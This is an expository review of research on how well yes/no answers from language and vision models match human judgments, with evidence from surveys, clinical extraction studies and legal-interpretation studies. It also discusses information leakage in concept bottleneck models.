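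When prompted, the people in the other smoking households said they smoked only outside. The researchers suspect that these people had thought the question was about smoking inside the house. If so, the question was ambiguous, since "in the household" can describe either the people or the place, and rewording it could remove the ambiguity. The respondents may also have been reluctant to admit to smoking. That is a risk when people are asked about their own behaviour, but not when a reader judges a text.

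### Why people seldom notice

In their first experiment, Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would make the same choice. The guesses averaged about two-thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even when hardly anyone else agreed, most people believed they were in the majority. Their estimates rose for choices that more than 80% of others shared, so they weren't ignoring the task, but they were poor at telling which of their answers were unusual.

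*Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a think-aloud study of questionnaires about habits, reports similar results. One participant immediately noticed that "Drinking alcohol is something I do frequently" is vague, because once a week is frequent for some people and not for others. Participants rarely noticed this kind of vagueness. The researchers recorded only two cases in which participants doubted their answer because of subjective wording, compared with 64 in which they interpreted an item differently from what its designers intended.

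People also make little use of easily available definitions. Conrad and Schober repeated their laboratory questions on a computer, where respondents could click on a term to see what it covered. Respondents who knew only that definitions were available clicked in 23% of the complicated cases. When respondents were told in the instructions that they needed the definitions to be sure of understanding correctly, they clicked in 83%.

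Survey respondents may take less care over a question's meaning than users of an embedding do, because they lose nothing if they misunderstand it. To test a similar difference, the researchers gave some people a search task in which they had to find the rent for a home in a table organised by number of bedrooms. The floor plan showed a den that the occupants used as a bedroom, so anyone who miscounted would get the wrong rent. These people looked up definitions in 48% of complicated cases, about twice as often as people who answered the same kind of question in a survey. In the other 52%, they still relied on their own idea of a bedroom.

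A reader of an embedding is worse off than either group. In these experiments, respondents could ask for an official definition. The answerer's rule for "specific location" normally exists only in its answers, so even a reader who suspects a misreading has no definition to consult.

### From words and households to passages of text

Most of this research used single words or questions about people's own lives, but the reader of an embedding has to judge a passage. The laboratory interviews are the closest parallel, because respondents applied a question to a case that someone else had described, sometimes in writing.

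A passage can make a question easier to answer. If the next sentence gives the address, readers don't need to decide whether "my mother's" is a specific location. A passage can also be ambiguous, so two people who agree on what counts as a location may disagree about whether "Georgia" is a place or a friend. In the brain models, the answerer sees only ten words, which removes much of the context that would help.

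Annotators often disagreed about the same posts in the emotion-labelling task in *HUME*, which provides some direct evidence about text. The disagreement could come from mixed feelings in the posts, careless answers, or annotators using different rules. To find out how much comes from different rules, researchers would need to give each annotator the same posts again some weeks later, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with their list of items.

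When readers disagree, no answerer can match all of them, and following the majority can produce a rule that no reader holds. Suppose three readers judge whether "in Europe", "at my mother's" and "somewhere up north" are specific locations. The first accepts Europe and the mother's house, the second accepts Europe and the north, and the third accepts the mother's house and the north. Each phrase gets two votes out of three, so the majority accepts all three phrases, although every reader rejects one. An answerer trained on those votes would match the majority on every phrase, but all three readers would still misread its answers.

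## Model answers compared with human answers to the same question

People disagree about borderline cases but agree about most texts, so researchers can still measure how often a model's answers match human answers. Some studies have used ordinary texts and images, where most cases are clear, while others have used wording chosen because people dispute it.

### Fifty-four labelled datasets

Benara and colleagues tested their question-answering models on 54 datasets whose texts were already labeled yes or no. Each dataset has one question, such as whether a text contains irony, involves crime, supports feminism or asks about a location. Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3 8B and an OpenAI model all had fairly high average accuracy. The OpenAI model scored slightly higher than the other two, though the paper calls it GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.

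The models did worst on "Is the input about math research?" The texts labelled "no" come from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contain numbers, mathematical notation and statistical analysis. The models answered "yes" for most texts with either label, so their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Benara and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the models' answers and the labels to the difficulty of the task and the lack of prompts written for it. Another likely reason is that the answers and labels were based on different criteria. The labels seem to depend on a text's field, whereas the models seem to have answered yes for any text with enough mathematics in it. That answer is wrong for a chemistry paper with a few equations, but it would be reasonable for a statistics paper that proves a theorem, since the question doesn't exclude such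 papers.

The effect of such a difference on accuracy depends on the collection. For example, a model might answer yes for every mathematics paper and for 90% of papers from other quantitative fields. If the collection contains only these two kinds of paper, in equal numbers, the model's accuracy is 55%. If it contains 20 papers of each kind and 960 recipes and news stories, for which the model correctly answers no, the model is right about 982 of 1,000 texts. However, 18 of its 38 yes answers are still wrong according to the labels. Someone who checked a random sample of this larger collection would probably conclude that the model understood the question.

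Benara and colleagues consider these tasks harder than those in their brain study, where the questions are simpler and each text has ten words. The test datasets average more than 50 words per text, and some texts have over 1,000. A model may well make fewer clear mistakes about short texts, though short texts probably include more borderline cases.

### A radiologist's own questions

In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) built what is in effect a question-answer embedding for hospital records. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions about chest X-ray reports, including "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" and "Is this patient normal?" The language model Flan-T5-XXL answered them, and a linear model used the answers to predict 12 diagnostic labels. To check some of the language model's answers, the radiologist marked which findings applied to each of 50 reports.

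Agreement varied between questions. McInerney and colleagues describe the model's answers as far from perfect but good enough to suggest that a model can extract such findings "with some fidelity". Some of the 105 findings never appeared in the 50 reports, and scores for rare findings depend on very few cases. The comparison also involves only one radiologist, and another might define a "normal" patient differently.

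The researchers ran a larger test that involved predicting whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the diagnosis codes in the patients' records as the correct answers and asked Flan-T5-XXL whether each patient had the conditions described by the ten most common codes. A linear model predicted readmission about as well from Flan-T5-XXL's answers as from the codes.

Some weights differed, however. Coronary atherosclerosis, a build-up of plaque in the heart's arteries, was one of the most important features when the answers came from the language model, but not when they came from the codes. McInerney and colleagues say that the condition doesn't make sense as a top feature and suspect that the answers were inaccurate. The codes also contain errors, so the comparison can't show which column is better. Still, two answer columns with the same name led to similar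 predictions but different conclusions about which features matter.

A weight can seem odd even when the answers are accurate. "Apical lucency", a dark area at the top of the lung, can be a sign of air around the lung, which can cause part of the lung to collapse. It should therefore make a label of partial collapse more likely, but its weight did the opposite. The researchers' explanation is that radiologists who find air around the lung, which can be an emergency, often don't look for or report the collapse. If so, the answers may be accurate and the weight may reflect how radiologists write reports.

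McInerney and colleagues also warn that, conversely, an explanation can make clinical sense even if the answers behind it are false. They recommend questions whose answers a reader can check against the record. A clinician can probably verify that a patient has an enlarged heart, but whether the patient is "at risk of death" is itself a prediction.

### Agreement and prediction in appendicitis

A similar study, *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026), measures both agreement and prediction using Dutch emergency department reports on patients with acute abdominal pain. Qwen 2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, extracted 16 signs and symptoms from each report. Two emergency physicians did the same, and the researchers used their own labels as the standard.

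The agreement figures below come from 236 reports. The prediction figures come from 68 of those reports. Each prediction figure is the probability that the appendicitis model ranks a random patient with appendicitis above a random patient without it.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with researchers | Appendicitis prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, minimal prompt | 91.0% | 0.871 |
| Qwen, optimised prompt | 92.9% | 0.911 |
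| First physician | 96.1% | 0.917 |
| Second physician | 95.1% | 0.924 |

With the optimised prompt, Qwen's answers led to predictions almost as good as those based on the physicians' answers, even though Qwen's error rate was noticeably higher. The published margins of error for the predictions are about ±0.02 or less, which seems too narrow for 68 patients. A standard formula gives about ±0.07, so the ranking in the last column is uncertain.

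The averages hide large differences between questions. These are some of the results for the minimal prompt on the 100 reports that the researchers used to develop their prompts:

| Sign or symptom | Agreement | Share of the researchers' positive cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Soft abdomen | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of appetite | 97% | 95% |
| Frequent urination | 95% | 50% |
| Fever | 86% | 95% |
| Nausea | 80% | 67% |
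| Onset of pain (acute or gradual) | 67% | 94% |

Qwen missed half of the patients with frequent urination, but its answers still matched the researchers' 95% of the time because few patients had the symptom. It also often reported an acute or gradual onset of pain where the researchers had not.

The two researchers who set the standard also agreed closely with each other. The physicians and Qwen received the same rules for some of the doubtful cases. For example, they had to answer no if tenderness at a particular point on the abdomen was "dubious". An embedding that supplies the questions without such rules would probably have lower agreement on these cases.

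### Concepts in images

Concept bottleneck models are the image counterpart of question-answer embeddings. They describe an image by named concepts, such as hair colour or the shape of a bird's bill, and then predict from those concepts alone. Having people label the concepts is expensive, so many researchers now get the labels from vision-language models, which process both images and text.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) checked three such models against human labels for a total of 193 concepts. The first figure in each cell below is precision, the share of the model's yes answers that match the human labels. The second is recall, the share of the human yes answers that the model also gave.

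| Model | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models did worst on images of simple objects in plain colours, which look like the easiest. Debole and colleagues suggest that these artificial scenes differ too much from the models' training data. Most of the disagreements with the labels on these images must be mistakes, because people rarely argue about whether a bright red object is red. The face images, by contrast, have concepts such as "young", "big lips" and "pale skin", and a model that disagrees with these labels may just be using a different standard. The study counts both kinds of disagreement as errors.

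Good concept labels and good predictions often didn't go together. In the bird task, a model trained on expert concept labels scored 0.69 for naming the species and 0.91 for concept accuracy. A model trained on CLIP's ratings named the species almost as well (0.68) but scored only 0.25 for concept accuracy. A third model, trained on Grounding DINO's labels, scored much higher than the CLIP model on concepts (0.79) but lower on species (0.60).

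The concept scores are puzzling because Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under a curve, for which guessing normally gives 0.5. A score of 0.25 would mean that the concepts were usually backwards, so Debole and colleagues may have used a different scale. The gaps between the models are still large, and they are in the same direction as the gaps in precision and recall. A model can predict well with poor concepts through leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes.

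### Insurance disputes

American judges often interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, and one federal judge has asked chatbots what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" mean. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are suitable for this, using 138 invented insurance disputes. In a dispute of this type, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline, a child is later injured on it, and the question is whether the insurance covers the contractor.

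An earlier study had collected answers from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama and colleagues put the same disputes to 15 models:

- eight versions of Llama 3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters
- two versions each of OLMo-2 7B and Gemma 7B
- Ministral 8B, GPT-2 and GPT-4

The researchers worded each question in nine ways. Some versions changed the order of "yes" and "no", some asked whether the person was *not* covered, some asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and others offered two lettered options. The researchers then converted every answer to "covered" or "not covered".

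A model that correctly interpreted the dispute and all nine wordings should give the same judgment each time. This happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, switching from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" changed the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points. Even with the plainest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, so their answers can hardly have depended on the details.

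The result is better for GPT-4, which gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that somebody is not covered, which many people would also find confusing. Question-answer embeddings mostly use plain questions, and the models rarely departed from their own majority judgment with the plain wording.

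A model's stable answer can still differ from most people's. With the plain wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation between disputes in the share of people who said "covered". The figure for the larger Llama model trained to follow instructions was 52%, and no other model exceeded 27% with any wording. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

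GPT-4 was also much more decisive than people were. Let Δ be its probability of "covered" minus its probability of "not covered", so that −1 means a certain no and +1 a certain yes. The published slope and cut-off imply that the best-fitting line is roughly

share of people who say "covered" = 0.565 + 0.26Δ

A probability near 0 or 1 from GPT-4 doesn't mean that people agree. The line predicts that about 30% of people thought the loss was covered when GPT-4 gave coverage a probability of 0, and that about 18% did not say it was covered when GPT-4 gave a probability of 1.

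It can be hard to say whether GPT-4 or people are right when they disagree, as in the largest published disagreement. Belinda's insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did. The prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house seems to qualify. But paint isn't water. GPT-4 may have answered the narrow question about the source, while people considered the whole policy.

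### How many is "many"?

A single word can make a question vague. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) asked 203 people to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many horses in the image" described what they saw. The 1,089 images showed between 2 and 100 objects, and the statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of". As the number of objects increased, ratings for "many" rose gradually and those for "a few" fell, with no clear point at which either word started or stopped applying.

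The researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of five vision-language models: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo. They tested most of the models in three ways, by measuring how probable each statement was as a description of the image, asking for a rating from 0 to 100, and offering all the statements as multiple-choice options.

LLaVA-OneVision had the highest correlation with the human ratings, 0.54, for "a lot of" in the first test. The dataset has only about three ratings per statement (20,300 in total), so the human figures are noisy too and perfect agreement was not possible.

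A single model's results also depended on the test. For "a lot of", Molmo's correlation with people was −0.21 in the first test and 0.35 in the multiple-choice test. When the researchers asked for ratings, the models mostly gave scores at the extremes of the scale, even though the prompt listed 21 values.

In the rating test, the LLaVA models accepted "some" for any number of objects, whereas people found it less suitable as the number grew. Wong and colleagues suggest that the models took "There are some apples" to mean only that there are apples. This is a legitimate meaning, but apparently not the one most participants had in mind. In the multiple-choice test, the same models treated "some" much more like "a few", so one model can apply different rules to the same word in different tests.

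### Rules and their purposes

The best evidence that models can match people's judgments comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026). The study used short stories about rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs meant to keep out unruly pets. A blind man who brings in his well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, and someone who brings in an unruly monkey does the reverse. In other versions, the character breaks both or neither. On a seven-point scale, 115 people rated whether the character had broken the rule.

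Some of the stories were already online, so the models could have seen them in training. The researchers therefore wrote matching new stories after Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had finished training. All four models still gave weight to both text and purpose. With the new stories, people relied slightly less on the text, which the researchers hadn't expected, and the models shifted in the same direction.

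A second experiment used Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with four different system prompts and with the rating scale in both directions. The correlations between the models' average ratings and people's had a minimum of 0.775 and a median of 0.91.

These correlations are much higher than those in the insurance study, but half of the cases were clear by design. When a character breaks both the text and the purpose of a rule, or neither, almost everyone gives the same answer. This can produce a high correlation even if a model gets the difficult cases the wrong way round, as these invented ratings show:

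| What the character breaks | People's average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | 6.5 | 7 |
| Text only | 5 | 3 |
| Purpose only | 3 | 5 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.76 even though the people give more weight to the text and the model gives more weight to the purpose. The real models did better than this, and in the second experiment the text mattered more than the purpose for the models as a group. But a correlation of 0.91 across all cases doesn't mean that agreement is equally close on guide dogs.

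The stories also provide more guidance than the insurance disputes or the questions in an embedding, because they include the rule's purpose, which shows which two considerations to weigh. The embedding question "Does the input mention a specific location?" has no stated purpose, and a reader plotting journeys on a map may need a different answer from one studying how people describe rooms.

The two studies differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Most of the models in the insurance study were older or smaller, and some had not been trained to follow instructions. The insurance study also reworded the question, sometimes with a negation, while Nunes and colleagues changed the general instructions and the numbers on the scale. Nobody has run the same models on both sets of materials, so it isn't clear how much each difference matters.

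Even where the averages matched, the models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the typical spread of ratings for the same case was 1.16 points among people, but between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models. The researchers had already set each model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to match people's spread as closely as possible. Running a model repeatedly therefore underestimates how much readers would disagree.

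### One answer where people see several

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define ambiguity collapse as a model applying only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion through which people usually work out such meanings. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity. The paper is a conceptual analysis with case studies and does not measure how common the problem is.

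One of its examples is close to a question-answer embedding. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages refer to such acts. Someone who sees only a yes or a no on the list can't tell that there was any doubt, or what it was about.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models, like people and institutions, often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. But they argue that models apply their choices on a much larger scale, that users tend to treat the output as final, and that there is usually no procedure for tracing or challenging the decision. By contrast, a court that interprets "sex acts" has to give reasons, and another court can disagree.

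The embedding's designer is partly responsible for the collapse, because a model that could explain both sides of a case still has to answer yes or no, as a human annotator would. Designers can keep some of the doubt by storing the model's probability of a yes instead of a 1 or a 0. In the chest X-ray study, this raised the prediction score by 0.06. But GPT-4's answers to the insurance disputes show that this probability can be a poor estimate of how many people would say yes.

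Choices can also become harder to reverse when others build on them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of social scientists who use a model to label posts as "toxic" and then treat those labels as the truth in later work. Distilling an embedding has a similar effect, because the small model learns the large model's borderline decisions along with its clear ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between several models does not show that an answer is right. They cite an experiment in which different models applied principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. The researchers who ran the experiment treated such disagreement as a fault to remove. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that several answers are reasonable, and argue that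 if all the models had agreed, there would still have been a choice between reasonable answers, but nobody would have noticed it.

### Whether better models will close the gap

Singh and colleagues expect unfaithful answers to become less of a problem as language models improve. Debole and colleagues also consider waiting for better models a natural solution, but they note that larger models cost more to run and recommend designing systems that tolerate poor labels.

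The insurance study partly supports this expectation. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each model explained with its best wording.

| Model | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 6% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 20% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 60% |

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. Many of the failures described above look like ordinary mistakes that better models should stop making, such as counting a chemistry paper as mathematics, missing a symptom or getting a colour wrong.

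Disagreement among readers limits how often any model can match their answers. If a share p of readers would answer yes to a question about a text, the share who agree with a model's answer is at most the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 90% if nine readers in ten say yes and 50% if they are evenly split.

If 850 of 1,000 texts are clear and the other 150 divide readers evenly, a model that makes mistakes on 5% of the clear texts would agree with a randomly chosen reader on about 88% of all texts. A model that makes no mistakes on them would agree on 92.5%. The improvement comes entirely from the clear texts, because both models agree with the reader on 50% of the borderline ones.

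A better model could still get closer to the majority answer on texts where readers lean one way. It could also become more consistent, which would make its rule easier for a reader to learn. But neither change would make the model follow that reader's own rule, because someone would still have to tell it whose rule to follow.

It is unclear whether a better model should answer as people do. People who have four seconds to judge a rule violation rely more on the rule's purpose than people who have to wait 15 seconds. Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to their prompts, although the limits did not affect how long a model could take. The reminders did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. The answers of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but smaller than most of the first group, changed in the same direction as people's. Those of GPT-5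 Mini and Qwen 3 changed in a different way. The researchers argue that a model whose answers are unaffected by an irrelevant time limit may understand the rule better, even though its answers are less like people's.

The most recent models in these studies are GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. Nunes and colleagues varied how much each model reasoned before answering, but did not compare the results with human data. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reduced the effect of breaking the rule's text from 0.79 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that breaking the text always changed the answer from no to yes. In an embedding built with that model, changing the reasoning setting could therefore change the answers to the same question for some difficult cases.

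## Concept models whose dimensions carry more than their names say

Researchers who build question-answer embeddings don't normally train the answerer on the brain responses or similarity ratings that its answers will later predict. Designers of concept bottleneck models often do train on the prediction target, and experiments on these models show that this can change what a named dimension contains, even when the yes/no answers stay accurate.

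### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder, usually a neural network, takes an input such as a photograph of a bird and gives it one value for each named concept. The head, which can be a weighted sum as in QA-Emb, then predicts the target, such as the species, from those values. A user can see the concept values behind a prediction and correct any that are wrong, and the head then predicts again.

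Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the head learns to predict the target from the true labels.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's output.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising λ × (concept error) + (target error).

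In joint training with a small λ, the encoder can lower the total error more by helping the head than by getting the concepts right. Soft concept values can also carry more information than hard ones, because they are probabilities rather than just 0 or 1. For example, 0.6 and 0.9 both mean yes, but the head can treat them differently.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, or how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Joint training may lead the encoder to store clues about the spread in the value for grade. The recommendations would improve, but a doctor who corrected the grade would also erase those clues without knowing it.

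### An accurate concept with extra information

Leakage is information beyond what a concept's name describes. Parisini and colleagues define it using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let cᵢ be the true label of concept i, ĉᵢ the value the encoder gives it, and y the target.

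- Leakage about the target means that I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y), so the learned value of a concept reveals more about the target than the true label does.
- Leakage between concepts means that I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), so the learned values of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true labels do.

Only the excess counts, because true concepts usually reveal something about the target and about each other.

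Parisini and colleagues illustrate both kinds with artificial data that has two yes/no concepts. The target is yes if at least one concept is yes (c₁ OR c₂). These invented values show how an encoder could leak on this task:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Target | Learned value for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

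With a cut-off of 0.5, the learned values give the right answer for concept 1 every time. But they also reveal the target, which is no when the value is 0.1 and yes when it is 0.4 or 0.9.

If the four rows are equally common, the uncertainty about the target is 0.81 bits. The true label of concept 1 determines the target when it is yes and leaves one bit of uncertainty when it is no. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true label carries 0.31 bits of information about the target. The learned value carries all 0.81 bits. It also carries half a bit about concept 2, about which the true label of concept 1 carries no information.

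The trained networks behaved similarly. In an independently trained model, the values for concept 1 clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain predictions near 0.5. With joint training and λ = 1, the values also varied with the other concept and the target, although accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 was essentially the same. With λ = 0.01, the values for concept 1 followed the target more closely than they followed concept 1.

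In a further experiment with images of simple objects, accuracy scores did not reveal whether a model relied on extra information in its concept values. Two jointly trained models both scored 100%, after rounding, on the concepts and the target. Parisini and colleagues then replaced every concept value with the true 0 or 1. The model trained with λ = 0.1 lost no target accuracy, but the target accuracy of the one trained with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. Its concept values had already been on the right side of the cut-off, so the head must have relied on their exact size.

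### Measuring leakage in image models

Debole and colleagues, whose comparison of concept labels appears in the previous section, also measured leakage. They illustrate it with a hypothetical model that predicts a celebrity's gender from concepts such as "young". The encoder picks up the name of a basketball team in the picture and stores it in the value for "young", because the name helps to predict "male".

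Their measure works as follows:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the target, starting with the weakest.
2. Train two simple classifiers to predict the target from the weakest concept alone, one using the true labels and the other using the learned values. Repeat with the weakest two, the weakest three and so on.
3. Average the amount by which the learned values do better, counting any shortfall as zero, and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

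Concepts that are barely related to the target should predict it badly. If their learned values predict it well, they probably contain something else.

| Model | Source of the concept values | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Network that learned from human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | CLIP's similarity scores | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | Network that imitates CLIP's scores | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
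| VLG-CBM | Network that imitates Grounding DINO's labels | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Naïve | Network that imitates LLaVA's yes/no answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Human labels did not prevent leakage. In the standard model for faces, "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most. The last model in the table most resembles a distilled question-answer embedding, because a small network imitates a larger model's yes/no answers and passes on its raw scores. This model had almost the maximum leakage on faces and very little on birds.

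Poor concepts can still get a low leakage score. VLG-CBM scored 0.06 on shapes, but its concepts there contained so little information that its predictions were close to guessing. A high score can have more than one cause. If a column called "young" recorded beards instead of age, it would predict gender well and count as leaky, but it would be simpler to say that the column is misnamed.

LaBo is the most relevant model for question-answer embeddings because it uses CLIP unchanged and trains only the head. Its high scores on shapes and faces therefore can't come from training the encoder on the target.

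### Why probabilities can leak without training on the target

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen with an experiment in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. They generated points in four groups and trained a small network to predict one yes/no concept. By design, knowing the concept didn't help predict the target, called A or B here.

| Concept | Target | Network's probability for the concept |
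|---|---|---|
| no | A | near 0 |
| no | B | below 0.5 |
| yes | A | above 0.5 |
| yes | B | near 1 |

The network draws a boundary between the two "no" groups and the two "yes" groups, and its probability depends on a point's distance from that boundary. That distance differs between the groups, so the probability reveals the target even though the concept doesn't. A classifier that used the probabilities predicted the target with 85.6% accuracy. With yes/no values, accuracy was 49.5%, the same as guessing.

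In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that definition, the leakage here is about 36 percentage points.

Lockhart and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise only 3 and 4, then removed the 3s and 4s from the data. They used the network's two probabilities to predict whether each remaining digit was odd or even. Accuracy was 67.3% with the probabilities and 50.5% with yes/no values in their place.

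But some of the information in a probability is legitimate. In another of their datasets, the concept could not be determined for one of the two target classes, so the network's uncertainty was a useful clue. Yes/no values hid this uncertainty and gave an accuracy of 51.9%. The researchers then ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, converted each output to yes or no, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, but with the same procedure, accuracy on the four-group data stayed at chance. The closest equivalent in QA-Emb is averaging the answers from two models and two prompts.

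### Leakage that depends on the reader

Lockhart and colleagues write that a cut-off prevents leakage completely. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, citing a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues that still found leakage, though weaker, with yes/no values. A cut-off removes all differences among the texts that get a yes, and among those that get a no. But if some answers differ from the true labels in ways related to the target, the column still carries extra information.

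Makonnen and colleagues propose a measure that captures this:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the target, first when only the true concepts are known and then when the learned values are known too. The estimate compares the errors of two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on both sets of values. The tests used mainly artificial data. The estimates generally fell as the leakage was reduced, though a few were negative, which is impossible for an actual amount of information.

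The measure depends on whose labels count as true. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the reader says no to 720. The answerer says yes to 90 of these, all borderline texts such as those about kitchens and relatives' houses. It says no to the other 630, of which only 30 are borderline. If the target has to do with home life, the answerer's location column helps predict it even when the reader's answers are already known. The column therefore leaks for this reader, although nobody trained the answerer on the target, but it wouldn't leak for a reader who shares the answerer's rule.

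Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make this dependence on a particular person part of their definition. They call a machine's concept aligned with a person's if the person's name for the concept can transfer to it without a change of meaning. In simplified notation, the machine's value m must have the form

m = μ(h, n)

where h is one of the person's concepts and n is random noise unrelated to anything else. This involves two conditions:

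- The machine's value depends on only one of the person's concepts. If that concept stays the same, changing anything else about the input makes no difference, apart from noise.
- As the person's concept increases, the average machine value always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues compare alignment to a set of knobs, one for each of the person's concepts. If turning the "colour" knob moves one machine value in a predictable direction, and no other knob moves that value, the person can safely call it "colour". They prove that aligned concepts don't leak.

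Under this definition, an answerer that makes random mistakes can still be aligned with a reader, but one that applies a different rule can't. For example, two answerers could each disagree with the reader on 9% of texts, one at random and the other because it counts kitchens as locations. They would have the same accuracy, but only the first could be aligned with the reader.

Anna and Ben from the first section illustrate this for readers. Anna says that neither "he told me a joke" nor "she stood in the kitchen" mentions a specific location. The answerer says no to the joke and yes to the kitchen, so it gives different answers to two sentences that she labels the same. Ben accepts the kitchen but rejects "somewhere up north", which the answerer accepts. The column is therefore not perfectly aligned with either reader's concept, and it disagrees with each of them on a different sentence.

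Marconato and colleagues say that perfect alignment isn't necessary, because people communicate well enough without fully agreeing on what words mean. Alignment also has to hold only for the cases that come up. A model that explains whether apples are ripe needs to match the user's idea of red, but not of blue. Likewise, a location column could work well for Anna on a collection of flight bookings and badly on one of family letters. Marconato and colleagues also warn that concept labels from language models can't guarantee alignment with a specific person, because the labels may mix several people's meanings.

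### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model can't reliably identify reptiles, for example, if "scales" is missing from its list. A model without leakage can't make up for the gap, so its predictions are worse.

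He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the target, and the information about each concept stays in its own part of the model's representation. A person can then correct one concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when all its concepts have their true values.

He tested the idea on bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model had 22 named values and 500 unnamed ones, which gave it plenty of room for extra information. He compared it with an independently trained model that had only the named values.

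| | With unnamed values | Named values only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (area under the curve) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, they shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Two models with only named values, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.01.

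Espinosa Zarlenga asks researchers to control leakage instead of eliminating it, to test models with incomplete lists of concepts, and to develop ways to measure benign leakage. He also wants anyone who claims that leakage destroys interpretability to state a criterion that evidence could contradict.

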